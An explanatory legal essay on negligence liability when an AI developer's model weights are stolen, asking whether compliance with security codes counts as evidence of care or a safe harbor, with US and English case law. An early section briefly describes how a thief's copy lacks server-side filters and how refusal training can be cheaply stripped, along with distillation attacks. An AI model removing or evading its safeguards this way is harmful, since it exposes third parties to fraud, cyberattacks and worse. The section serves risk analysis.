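# Compliance with Security Codes and Standards After AI Model Weights Are Stolen: Evidence of Care or Safe Harbor

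## Stolen model weights, negligence and what a code can prove

An AI developer that sells access to a model usually doesn't give customers the model itself. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups publish codes on how to protect such systems, and developers follow them partly because they hope compliance will count in their favor if their security fails. Suppose that a developer followed a published security code, but thieves copied its model anyway and someone used the copy to injure a third person. If the injured person sues, the developer's compliance might be one piece of evidence that it took care, create a presumption in its favor, or defeat the claim outright. The effect depends on the country and the kind of code, and often on whether a legislature has written a special rule.

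### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has many billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model with enough suitable chips. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, described weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warned that an attacker who obtained them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

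The abuse is unrestrained because most of a developer's safeguards are not in the stolen files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and monitoring that lets a developer cut off malicious users. These run on the developer's own systems, so a thief's copy lacks them. The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but it is cheap to undo. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team stripped it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, would cost more to alter, though far less than it cost to train. The developer also cannot recall or repair the copy after the theft.

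Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and these "open-weight" models carry many of the same risks as stolen ones. But a developer that plans a release can prepare for it, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues write that a stolen model may bring those risks "potentially without any of the mitigations".

When model weights are stolen, the developer loses its investment and perhaps its lead over competitors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists a separate danger, that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely. Much of the harm would then fall on people who never dealt with the developer, as victims of fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, a biological weapon built with the model's help.

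This is still a forecast, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's own weights appears to have come to light by early December 2026. The nearest case is that of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two intrusions in October 2026. The company's investigation found that the earlier one affected the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In *Fireworks AI Breach*, the security engineer David (2026) takes the company's update to mean that the attacker reached incomplete model weights, which is not the same as stealing a working model. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,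 billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks blamed a financially motivated criminal group. The case does show how far the losses from one breach can spread. Uber traced the exposure of its drivers' license data to Fireworks, and Notion and the coding company Cursor traced their own incidents to it, though David cautions that nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

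People also use the word "theft" for distillation, which Just Security describes as training a "student" model to reproduce the behavior of a "teacher" model. This requires the teacher's answers but not its weights. American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer defends against distillation by monitoring how customers use its service, and against weight theft by securing its files, staff and machines, so care in one respect proves little about care in the other.

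### The elements of negligence

Someone harmed by the use of a stolen model would probably sue the developer for negligence, the general claim in American and English law for harm done through carelessness. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

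*McCarthy v. Weathervane Seafoods*, a 2011 case, shows how the elements of negligence fit together. It is reprinted in CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of a casebook for law students. McCarthy, a repairman, climbed a ladder behind a restaurant and fell when it slid. The restaurant owed visitors a duty to keep the premises reasonably safe. The alleged breach was grease on the pavement, which kitchen staff dripped on the way to the dumpster. The power washer had broken two months before the accident, and nobody replaced it. McCarthy said the grease made the ladder slip (causation) and that the fall injured him badly (damage). The judge found this enough for the claim to go forward.

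In a case over stolen weights, the breach would be careless security. To prove causation, a plaintiff would have to show that the carelessness led to the theft and that the theft led to the injury. Duty is harder to establish, since courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. Compliance with a security code is mainly relevant to breach. The theft alone does not prove breach, because reasonable care means what a sensible developer would have done with the knowledge available beforehand, and a sufficiently able attacker may defeat sensible precautions.

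### How much care is reasonable

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. To decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if B < P × L. In the usual modern reading, P is the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of the accident.

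Suppose a security measure costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $100 million a year to $50 million. Because the measure prevents $50 million in expected losses each year for $20 million, a developer that goes without it looks careless.

L includes other people's losses. If only $500 million of the $5 billion would fall on the developer, the measure would save the developer only $5 million a year, too little to justify buying it. The economic case for liability is that a developer that must pay for outsiders' losses has a reason to count them.

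The weak point is P. If the same measure cuts the chance only from 2% to 1.7%, it saves $15 million, and a sensible developer might skip it. There are no confirmed thefts from frontier developers to count, so neither side can show from experience which estimate is closer to the truth. Courts rarely do this arithmetic anyway. American judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, and English judges weigh the likelihood and gravity of harm against the cost of avoiding it without assigning figures. This makes a published code attractive, because its drafters have already decided which precautions are worth having. Whether a court should defer to them depends partly on who they were and what authority they had.

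### Statutes, codes and standards

A statute binds everyone within its terms. California's SB 53, for instance, imposes transparency duties on frontier developers covering their safety frameworks and incident reporting. In American law, a violation can also help a private claimant through negligence per se, the rule that an unexcused breach of a safety statute is itself negligence toward the people it protects. McCarthy's argument from a New Hampshire ladder statute failed because the statute covered only the state and its subdivisions as employers. His claim about the grease survived because it rested on ordinary care rather than a statute. English courts instead ask whether Parliament intended a breach of the statute to give victims a separate right to sue.

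A regulator-backed code is voluntary, but a public authority has sponsored or approved it and pays attention to who follows it. The main example for AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which includes information security. A developer that signs the Code or one of its chapters is a Signatory. Bengio and colleagues say the Code is meant to help developers comply with their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI. Those duties bind developers whether or not they sign.

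A harmonised standard is more formal. A European standards organization writes it at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the company as meeting the legal duties the standard covers until someone shows otherwise.

Private standards have no such backing unless a legislature gives them legal effect, as New Hampshire did when it adopted the International Building Code, written by a private association, into state law. Many companies use ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and an auditor can certify that a company meets it. The certificate may reassure customers and insurers, but without legislation, how much weight it gets in a lawsuit depends on the court. A document's title therefore doesn't reliably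 show its legal force, and a developer that claims to have "followed the standard" still has to explain what legal effect the standard has.

### From inadmissible to immunity

Compliance can have five different effects in a lawsuit. They run from useless to the developer to decisive.

| Effect of compliance | Who must prove what | May the court require more care than the code does? |
|---|---|---|
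| Inadmissible | The claimant proves breach; the developer may not use its compliance to answer | Yes; the code plays no part |
| Evidence of care | The claimant proves breach; the developer may offer its compliance in reply | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer proves compliance; the claimant must then rebut the presumption of care | Yes, if the claimant rebuts it |
| Affirmative defense | The developer proves compliance and wins even if the claimant has proved all four elements | No; it may only examine whether the developer complied |
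| Immunity | The developer shows that it meets the conditions for protection, often before trial | No; the court never reaches the question of care |

Courts rarely exclude evidence of compliance with a code or standard in negligence cases, because the dispute is about the defendant's conduct. Some American courts do exclude it in strict product liability cases, reasoning that those claims concern the product rather than its maker's care.

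A court can treat a broken rule as evidence of negligence without requiring the jury to find negligence, as in *Civic v. Signature Collision Centers* (2019), also in CALI's chapter. A woman fell at a gap in a ramp outside a repair shop, and her expert testified that the gap did not meet the District of Columbia's building code. She wanted the judge to tell the jurors that they had to find negligence if they found a violation. The judge told them only that they could consider a violation as evidence, and the appeals court approved. Where compliance is likewise only evidence of care, the jury may find a developer's compliance with a code persuasive, or may find that a sensible developer would have done more.

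How much a rebuttable presumption adds to ordinary evidence of care depends on its wording. The claimant in a negligence case already has to prove breach, so a bare presumption that the developer took care may add little. In American federal courts, a presumption by default requires the other side to produce some evidence against it but does not shift the final burden of proof. The presumption helps the developer substantially when the legislature also raises what the claimant must show, for instance by requiring stronger proof than usual or proof that the code itself was inadequate.

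Suppose the code did not require the $20 million measure and the developer did not adopt it. A claimant can use Hand's arithmetic against the developer if compliance is merely evidence of care, and can use it to attack a presumption of care. If compliance is an affirmative defense, the arithmetic is irrelevant. The claimant must instead show that the developer did not comply, and the parties argue at trial about audits, exceptions and what the code's words mean. If compliance confers immunity, the claimant may not reach trial and so may never see the developer's internal records about the measure.

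A safe harbor protects those who meet defined conditions from some or all liability, even if a court would otherwise find them negligent. Affirmative defenses and immunities fit that definition, but a rebuttable presumption does not, because the court may still find that the developer should have done more. Politicians and lobbyists sometimes call it a safe harbor anyway. Even a true safe harbor can be narrow. For example, a legislature might shield a company from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, but still leave it to pay full compensation.

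### Fines and damages

A regulator's power to fine the developer is separate from a victim's right to recover damages, though people who write about compliance often conflate the two. A regulator enforces statutory duties, generally without having to prove that anyone was harmed, and the fine goes to the public purse. A victim must prove damage and causation to receive compensation. Compliance with a code may fully satisfy the regulator and still be only evidence in the victim's case, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

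Whether a developer owes a penalty under SB 53 does not settle whether it is liable to a victim. A developer that reports a theft late may owe a penalty, but the late report did not cause the theft, so a victim could recover for it only by showing that an earlier warning would have prevented the injury. Another developer might publish its safety framework, follow it, report the theft on time and owe no penalty. A victim could still argue that the security described in the framework was too weak for such a dangerous model.

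## Compliance as evidence of reasonable care in American negligence law

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find that evidence insufficient. Judges settled on this approach in the nineteenth century, largely in railroad cases. Courts will probably treat an AI developer's compliance with a security code the same way, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

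### A railroad crossing in Detroit

In May 1884, Elijah Smith was driving into Detroit in a buggy with his wife. Houses, a barn and an orchard in bloom hid the railroad track from travelers until they were within fifteen or twenty feet of it. The Smiths stopped for several minutes, apparently to listen, and a train passed on a neighboring line. They drove on while that train was still audible, and a Grand Trunk train killed them both. The railroad had posted no flagman at the crossing.

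When Smith's estate sued, the railroad replied that a Michigan statute made the state railroad commissioner responsible for deciding where flagmen were needed. The commissioner had not ordered one for this crossing. The trial judge nevertheless told the jurors that the railroad could have a duty beyond the statute to provide a flagman, gates or some other warning if the crossing reasonably required it, and they awarded the estate $5,000.

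The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Grand Trunk Ry. Co. v. Ives* (1892), upheld the award, reasoning that neither a legislature nor a commissioner can "arbitrarily determine in advance" what ordinary care will require at every crossing in every future case. But a jury could require a flagman that no official had ordered only if someone showed that the crossing was more than ordinarily hazardous, for instance because traffic was heavy or something blocked the view. At a quiet country crossing, the usual bell and whistle would be enough.

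The railroad in *Ives* may well have broken other rules, which makes the case an imperfect test of compliance. Witnesses put the train's speed at twenty to forty miles an hour where a city ordinance allowed six, so the jury could have found the railroad careless without considering flagmen. But the Court ruled directly on the instruction, and it called the underlying rule "well nigh if not quite universal" among the states. Massachusetts judges had already explained the rule in *Eaton v. Fitchburg Railroad*, saying that when the legislature required certain warnings at crossings, it added to the railroad's ordinary duty of care, and the railroad still had to do whatever else was reasonably necessary.

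### Sections 288C, 14 and 16

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which set out the rules that courts have developed. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. Under section 288C of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), an actor who has obeyed a statute or regulation may still be negligent if "a reasonable man would take additional precautions". *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces that rule to *Ives*. A comment to the section also keeps the limit from *Ives*, that a court may accept the legal minimum as sufficient when nothing about the situation is special.

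Section 16 of the third Restatement keeps the rule that compliance with a relevant statute is evidence that the actor was not negligent, but a jury may still find the actor negligent for omitting a further precaution. Under the same section, an actor is not negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. A developer might rely on this if, for example, privacy law barred the staff monitoring that the claimant says it should have done.

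Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation of a statute is negligence per se, but only if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class it protects. Section 15 excuses a violation if, for example, the actor took reasonable care in trying to comply, or if complying would have been more dangerous than violating the statute.

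A violation can therefore settle whether the defendant breached its duty of care, but compliance ordinarily cannot. Under California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, jurors who find that the defendant broke no law must still decide whether it was negligent.

This imbalance follows from treating the rule as a minimum, though defendants have long complained about it. A driver who does 70 where the limit is 50 has fallen below that minimum, but one who obeys the limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly. The imbalance is less sharp in some courts. In *Ives*, the Court preferred to treat the train's speed as a circumstance from which jurors could infer negligence, and the District of Columbia judges in *Civic* took the same view of the gap in the ramp. Courts that follow this approach treat both violation and compliance simply as evidence.

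### Why a minimum may not be enough

The argument for the traditional rule is that safety rules set minimums, and a minimum does not address every risk, so a careful actor may have to do more than the rules require. A developer can challenge each step of this argument and would want to know which step is weakest for the code it followed.

Legislatures and agencies generally intend safety rules as minimums, and lawmakers sometimes say so. Congress did so for cars, providing that meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law" (quoted by the Arizona Court of Appeals, 2005). Most statutes contain no such sentence, and courts then presume that the rule is a minimum. Geistfeld defends this presumption with the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees about $1 trillion of consumer products a year. A 2007 review concluded that the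 agency had "serious scientific deficiencies" and could not meet its responsibilities. If regulators cannot examine every hazard even in prescription drugs, the American industry most heavily regulated for safety, then most safety rules probably leave some hazards unaddressed.

This is a presumption about typical rules, and Geistfeld quotes a critic, Lars Noah, who complains that courts repeat it without examining it. It may not fit some voluntary codes, because their drafters may aim to describe the best current practice rather than a minimum. A developer that meets such a code has better evidence of care than one that has only obeyed the law.

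Hand's formula is the easiest way to see why a minimum standard leaves risks uncovered. Geistfeld supposes that the duty of care covers two risks, with expected losses PL₁ and PL₂, but that the regulators considered only the first. The regulators will require a precaution only if its burden, B, is less than PL₁. A court must ask whether B is less than PL₁ + PL₂, so it may properly require precautions that the regulators did not.

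Suppose that requiring two employees to approve any copying of the weights would cost $30 million a year. The requirement would prevent expected annual losses of $18 million from outside hackers and $20 million from dishonest staff. The drafters of a code that covers only outside hackers would correctly leave it out, because it would cost more than the $18 million in losses they were considering. A court would count both kinds of loss, which total $38 million, and find the requirement worth its cost.

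A gap in the rules does not by itself prove carelessness, however. The claimant still has to identify a precaution, show that a sensible developer would have taken it, and connect its absence to the injury. If a code was written for ordinary companies, a developer holding weights that capable criminals and foreign governments want is like the railroad at the blind Detroit crossing in *Ives*, and a jury could reasonably expect it to do more than the code requires. If the drafters wrote the code for frontier developers, they presumably had that danger in mind, and the developer can argue that its situation was not special.

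A different objection is that regulators are better placed than jurors to decide what care is reasonable. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, described by Geistfeld, argued for a wider defense of regulatory compliance because regulators have expertise and can consider an activity as a whole, whereas jurors see only the facts of one case, and fear of their verdicts may discourage useful activities. In a theft case, jurors would know which attack had worked and might never hear about the ones that the code's measures had stopped. That is a good reason to give compliance real weight, but it doesn't show that the code's drafters considered the weakness the thief used. The Institute's 1998 Restatement volume on product liability continued to treat compliance as evidence that ordinarily does not decide the case.

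### Rules that fix the right level of care

Some rules set more than a minimum. Regulators may study a hazard thoroughly, compare the available precautions and choose the level of safety they think right. A jury that then requires a precaution they rejected is deciding a question the regulators already decided.

Geistfeld argues that when a statute or regulation rests on a policy choice that also decides an issue in a lawsuit, courts should defer to that choice even though they are not required to. He reasons that courts should respect the legislature and that it is better placed than they are to make policy. One of his examples is *Tarasoff*, the California case about a therapist's duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens. The court had to weigh the patient's privacy against the threatened person's safety. It relied on the balance the legislature had already struck in California's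 evidence code, which allowed a patient's confidences to a therapist to be disclosed when the patient was dangerous.

On his account, the same principle explains why violation can settle breach and why compliance occasionally can. In the example of the two-employee rule, regulators might have considered hackers and dishonest staff together, put the rule's cost at $50 million a year and its benefit at $38 million, and decided not to require it. A claimant who then says that a careful developer would have adopted the measure is contradicting the regulators on the question they answered, and a court that defers to them will reject the claim.

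This defense holds only while the regulators' comparison of costs and benefits is up to date. The comparison becomes outdated if the cost of the measure later falls to $25 million, or if someone invents a substitute at that price. The same is true if experts discover a further risk and the measure would prevent another $15 million in losses from it, because the benefit is then $53 million against a cost of $50 million. Geistfeld also puts the burden of proof on the defendant, which must show that the regulators aimed at the right level of care and considered all the risks that the duty covers. Since AI models and attacks on them change quickly, a developer would struggle to prove this about any rule more than a year or two old.

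The defense worked in *Ramirez v. Plough*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1993. A mother gave children's aspirin to her infant son, who had a cold, and he developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that left him severely disabled. The package warned about the disease in English, but she could read only Spanish. Plough, the manufacturer, knew that Spanish speakers bought the product and had advertised it to them in Spanish. Federal rules required the warning in English and allowed other languages but did not require them.

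The court did not let a jury decide whether a careful company would add a Spanish warning, though a jury might easily have thought so. It acknowledged that compliance is usually not a defense, cited the comment to section 288C on ordinary situations, and adopted the regulators' standard as the standard of care. Its main reason was that somebody has to decide which products need warnings in which languages, and lawmakers can gather the facts and hear from everyone affected. The court left open whether a company might be liable to a buyer misled by its Spanish advertising.

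*Ramirez* concerned a general choice about labels that would affect every nonprescription drug and that lawmakers had plainly considered. Many disputes over a theft of weights would be more particular, such as whether the developer should have closed a former contractor's account, and no regulator will have decided that in advance. The developer's chances improve if the claimant faults it for lacking an expensive, industry-wide measure and the public record shows that officials considered that measure and declined to require it.

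Geistfeld's principle goes beyond the evidence as an account of what courts already do. He concedes that neither judges nor commentators have named it, and the 1991 study found few if any cases in which compliance had barred liability under the existing rule. He also concludes that a deferring court *will* treat a thorough and up-to-date regulation as decisive, but the Restatement volume on product liability provides only that a court *may* do so. The principle is more useful as a guide to what a developer would have to prove.

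Congress can also displace state negligence law altogether, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption requires federal law, and courts are slow to infer it when Congress has not addressed the question.

### Whether the jury hears about compliance

Compliance can help a developer only if the jury learns of it. The main dispute over whether juries may hear such evidence comes from product liability, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's recent decision in a scaffold case shows why the dispute matters.

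Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold at work when its platform gave way. He claimed that the design was defective because a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. Werner, the manufacturer, wanted to tell the jury that the design met federal workplace safety rules and the voluntary standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but the trial judge excluded that evidence. Defense counsel covered the certification stickers on a sample scaffold before the jurors examined it. When the jurors asked whether the federal agency inspects every product on the market, the judge told them not to consider the agency at all. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

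In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Justice Mundy (2023) wrote the opinion upholding the exclusion of evidence that a scaffold complied with industry standards. Pennsylvania holds the seller of a defective product strictly liable even if it took "all possible care". In her view, the jury must judge the product, whereas compliance shows how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body thought. The manufacturer could still prove the physical features that made the scaffold compliant. Three of the six justices supported this reasoning, one short of a majority, and a fourth agreed only with the result.

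Chief Justice Todd's dissent in *Sullivan* (2023) drew on a survey by a manufacturers' group, which counted 44 states that admit evidence of compliance with government standards and 46 that admit evidence of compliance with voluntary ones. Only Montana joined Pennsylvania in excluding it. Sullivan's lawyers counted only fourteen other states whose highest courts allow the evidence in some circumstances, but even that count leaves Pennsylvania in a small minority. Todd also thought it unfair that a claimant could prove that a product failed a standard while the manufacturer could not prove that its product passed.

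Justice Mundy's reasoning helps a developer sued in negligence. She excluded evidence of compliance because it concerns conduct, and conduct is the issue in a negligence case. Sullivan had dropped his own negligence claim at trial. A victim of a stolen model might sue in strict liability to keep out evidence of compliance, but Pennsylvania's rule covers those who sell a product that reaches the user without substantial change. The developer never sold the thief's copy, and the thief may have removed its safeguards.

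Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, finds that the theory that best explains why courts admit compliance evidence raises the possibility of jurors deferring to someone else's weighing of a design. She would make admission depend on whether the jury should have to judge for itself if the design was defective, and whether the party offering the evidence has told the jury enough to work out what it is worth. In her view, a state that requires jurors to judge the design for themselves could reasonably exclude compliance evidence altogether, while other states should admit it with care.

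Her question about the jury's own judgment has some force in negligence too. The trial judge in *Ives* told the jurors that nobody else could supply their "criterion of judgment", and the Supreme Court approved. But compliance can help prove facts without requiring anyone to defer. It may show which precautions the developer took, and the code may show which ones experts considered feasible at the time. *The devil is in the details* (Yoka, 2025), an article for trial lawyers, makes a similar point about design-defect cases, where admissibility often depends on why a party offers the evidence.

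### A code that no legislature enacted

Sections 288C, 14 and 16 concern statutes and regulations, not voluntary security codes. Departing from a voluntary code is therefore not negligence per se, although the result could differ if a state required developers by statute to secure their weights. The third Restatement treats private standards and agencies' recommendations as forms of industry custom. Custom is evidence of what care requires, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for lacking radio receivers that most other tugs also lacked. The imbalance between violation and compliance therefore does not apply to a purely voluntary code, because a jury may find evidence of either one unpersuasive.

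Geistfeld's principle also gives courts less reason to defer here. Private drafters may have as much expertise as a regulator, or more, but a court owes them none of the respect it owes a legislature. An agency that publishes voluntary guidance falls in between, because it has public authority but has not decided that following the guidance is enough.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms and found that compliance is "almost never conclusive". Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what was feasible and what others were doing. Their sample was small and they drafted the article with ChatGPT's help, so its details deserve some caution, but the main finding agrees with the Restatements and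 with *Ives*.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla wanted to use a voluntary standard that defines levels of driving automation to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The judge allowed this, but in 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The verdict does not show what the jurors thought of the standard, which classifies automated systems but does not specify how safe they must be.

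The weight a code deserves depends on who wrote it, how closely it fits the risk, how current it is, how independent its drafters were of the companies it covers, and whether anyone checked that the developer followed it. No court has adopted this list for AI security, but it can be drawn from the product liability Restatement, which describes the rare regulation that a court may treat as decisive, and from Justice Donohue's concurrence in *Sullivan* (2023). She thought the scaffold manufacturer had failed to explain what the ANSI standards were, how they were developed, or what they were for.

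Compliance with a code is stronger evidence of care when a public body wrote it, because a public body is supposed to consider people outside the industry, including those whom a stolen model might injure. The drafting process also matters, and the Restatement looks for deliberation that was "full, fair, and thorough" and drew on substantial expertise. A developer could strengthen its case with the consultation record, particularly if it shows what the code's drafters thought about the measure now in dispute.

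A code should also address the danger that led to the injury. ISO/IEC 27001 is meant for any kind of organization, and a company applying it selects many of its controls through its own risk assessment. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that the developer had an orderly process, but much weaker evidence that it could keep a well-funded attacker away from one extremely valuable set of files. Compliance with a code that has specific requirements for storing and copying weights would be better evidence, unless the developer knew of a weakness that the drafters did not.

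Whether a recent code deserves more weight is harder to judge. The Restatement's drafters favored recent regulations because their assumptions are more likely to hold, which matters for AI security because it changes quickly. But Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom has authority because it reflects accumulated experience, and a standard for a new technology has little experience to draw on. With no confirmed thefts of frontier weights to learn from, the drafters of a new code are largely predicting which precautions will work. Regularly revising the code in light of intrusions at other companies would partly address both concerns.

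Justice Donohue's discussion of ladders shows why independence matters. She drew on a federal case about an ANSI ladder standard funded by an association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers. No interest group could hold more than a third of the committee's seats, which gave some protection. Yet the standard was based on current designs, and the federal judge found that its drafters had not meant to exclude an existing category of ladder made by companies represented on the committee. Justice Donohue asked whether such a standard does more than approve what the industry already does. A claimant could ask the same about a security code written by a few AI developers, especially if all of them already complied when it was published.

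Ladder manufacturers also tested their own products against that standard, on what she called an "honor system". A developer that certifies itself likewise gives the jury its own opinion of its security. An outside auditor's report is stronger evidence if the auditor examined the systems that held the weights and tested whether the controls worked. The date of the audit also matters. If the developer passed in January and switched off a required control in March, its certificate is poor evidence of the care it was taking when the weights were stolen in April.

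## Reliance on an official code when the developer knows more than the code

Few companies can redo the research behind an official safety limit, so following the limit is often sensible. English courts, like American ones, treat compliance with a code as evidence of care rather than a complete defense. They have also worked out in some detail, mostly in cases about work-related illness, when a defendant may no longer rely on a code. This depends largely on what the defendant knew.

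### The prudent employer

In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a widow sued her husband's employer after he died of a cancer caused by contact with oil at work. The factory doctor knew of the danger but had neither warned the men nor arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick asked what a "reasonable and prudent employer" would have done. Such an employer may follow a recognized practice that has long worked safely, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is "clearly bad". The employer must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the average precautions.

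Mr Justice Mustill refined the test in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about deafness among shipyard workers. He said that an industry may regard some risks as inescapable for a time, and that a court "must be slow to blame" an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow", that is, for doing no more than its competitors. He still held the shipyards liable from 1963, when a government booklet on noise left them "no excuse for ignorance". Official guidance can therefore fix the date when an employer's liability begins, as well as limit that liability.

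### Ninety decibels

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) is the fullest English discussion of reliance on an official code. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code on noise at work, which an expert committee had based on the latest research. The code recommended a limit of 90 decibels for steady noise lasting eight hours a day. It also warned that this limit would not remove all risk, because some people's hearing is more easily damaged. Until the end of 1989, no general regulation required employers to protect workers from noise.

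Mrs Baker started work in a knitting factory in 1971, aged fifteen, and spent the next eighteen years in noise of about 85 decibels. Her employer was well within the 90-decibel limit, since the decibel scale is logarithmic and 90 decibels carries roughly three times the sound energy of 85. She still suffered a slight hearing loss, which the trial judge valued at £5,000.

Judge Inglis rejected her claim. He did not accept that employers could plead ignorance of the danger below 90 decibels, since the code itself contained a warning about it. But he thought it would set "too high a standard" to expect them to ignore guidance that was "official and clear". Factory inspectors and noise consultants had used the same figure, partly because many people still worked in louder places. The code protected the employer because officials had decided how much risk was acceptable, and an ordinary employer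 could adopt their decision.

Two other companies in the litigation, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, knew more. Courtaulds, a large textile group, set up a noise committee, and in 1983 its lawyers and medical officer strongly recommended ear protection for anyone working in 85 to 90 decibels. Courtaulds also opposed a European proposal for an 85-decibel limit because of the cost, but did not argue that such noise was harmless. A Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 included a table showing that 10% of people exposed to 85 decibels for forty years would suffer hearing damage. The judge held that both companies understood the risk by early 1983. He allowed them two years to organize protection, so their liability began in 1985.

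The courts disagreed about when each company should have started protecting workers from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. The dates below are for negligence.

| Decision | Guy Warwick, a small clothing firm | Quantum, responsible for Mrs Baker's employer | Courtaulds and Pretty Polly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | January 1990 | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, 2009 | January 1988 | Late 1983 | Late 1983 |
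| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | January 1990 | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Lord Kerr, dissenting, 2011 | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

Mrs Baker had won in the Court of Appeal under the Factories Act 1961, which required a safe workplace so far as reasonably practicable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two, so she recovered nothing. The majority judged safety under the Act by the knowledge and standards of the time.

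Lord Dyson, one of the majority, said that following a relevant code "will often afford a defence" to negligence, but that no rule of law makes the code the standard of care. A code would not protect an employer, for example, if heavy lobbying by interested parties had weakened it, if everyone in the field, including workers and legislators, had become resigned to the danger, or if it had fallen behind science and technology. In his view, none of this applied to the 1972 code.

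The majority disagreed about the companies that knew more. Lord Mance pointed out that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had read the same published material on noise as everyone else, discovered nothing new, and concluded that the accepted limit was too lax. He said extra liability would be appropriate if a company's greater resources or diligence produced "relevant fresh knowledge", but not if they produced only a stricter opinion. Lord Dyson replied that the companies had understood that action was desirable, which was enough to make them liable. Lord Saville agreed with both judgments without choosing between them on this point. The judge's earlier date for the two companies therefore stood, but no majority endorsed Lord Mance's distinction between knowledge and opinion. Robert O'Leary, one of Mrs Baker's barristers, complained in *Factory fit* that the decision was unsatisfactory in some crucial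 areas, and not only for claimants.

### Why two judges would have held the employers liable

Lord Kerr thought that employers should not have relied on the code as they had, because it contained a warning that some workers might be hurt below 90 decibels. The code was described in its own text as a "blueprint for action", and he said it was certainly not a blueprint for inaction. The warning didn't include how many workers might be hurt, or how badly. A prudent employer should have wanted to know, and from 1976 a British Standard provided a way to estimate the number. Judge Inglis himself had found that a substantial minority of people would suffer significant hearing loss after long enough exposure to noise in the high 80s, and that cost was no good reason to withhold ear protection.

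Lord Kerr was particularly critical of the expert evidence. One noise engineer said he had advised companies on how to comply with the law and the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce. Lord Kerr thought an employer's duty was to ask how to avoid that harm. Lord Clarke, who decided the case mainly under the Factories Act, said that Lord Kerr's reasons had persuaded him on negligence too.

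Lord Saville thought the dissenters relied significantly on hindsight. Years of litigation had singled out the important documents from everything else an employer had to read, and no company in the 1970s seems to have used the statistical tables as Lord Kerr suggested. Lord Kerr's argument is stronger against a company whose main safety problem is the one the code addresses. A knitting firm had many hazards besides noise, whereas a frontier developer knows that its weights are among the most valuable things it owns. If it asks its auditors only whether it complies with a code, and never how someone might steal the weights, it repeats the mistake Lord Kerr described.

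### Codes with a legal effect set by statute

The 1972 code had no special status in court, but Parliament has given some later codes a defined role as evidence. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets Britain's workplace safety regulator approve a code with a minister's consent. Under section 17, failing to observe an approved code does not by itself make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings. In a prosecution, however, if the defendant is proved to have departed from a relevant provision, the court must treat the corresponding part of the offense as proved unless the defendant shows that they complied with the law in some other way.

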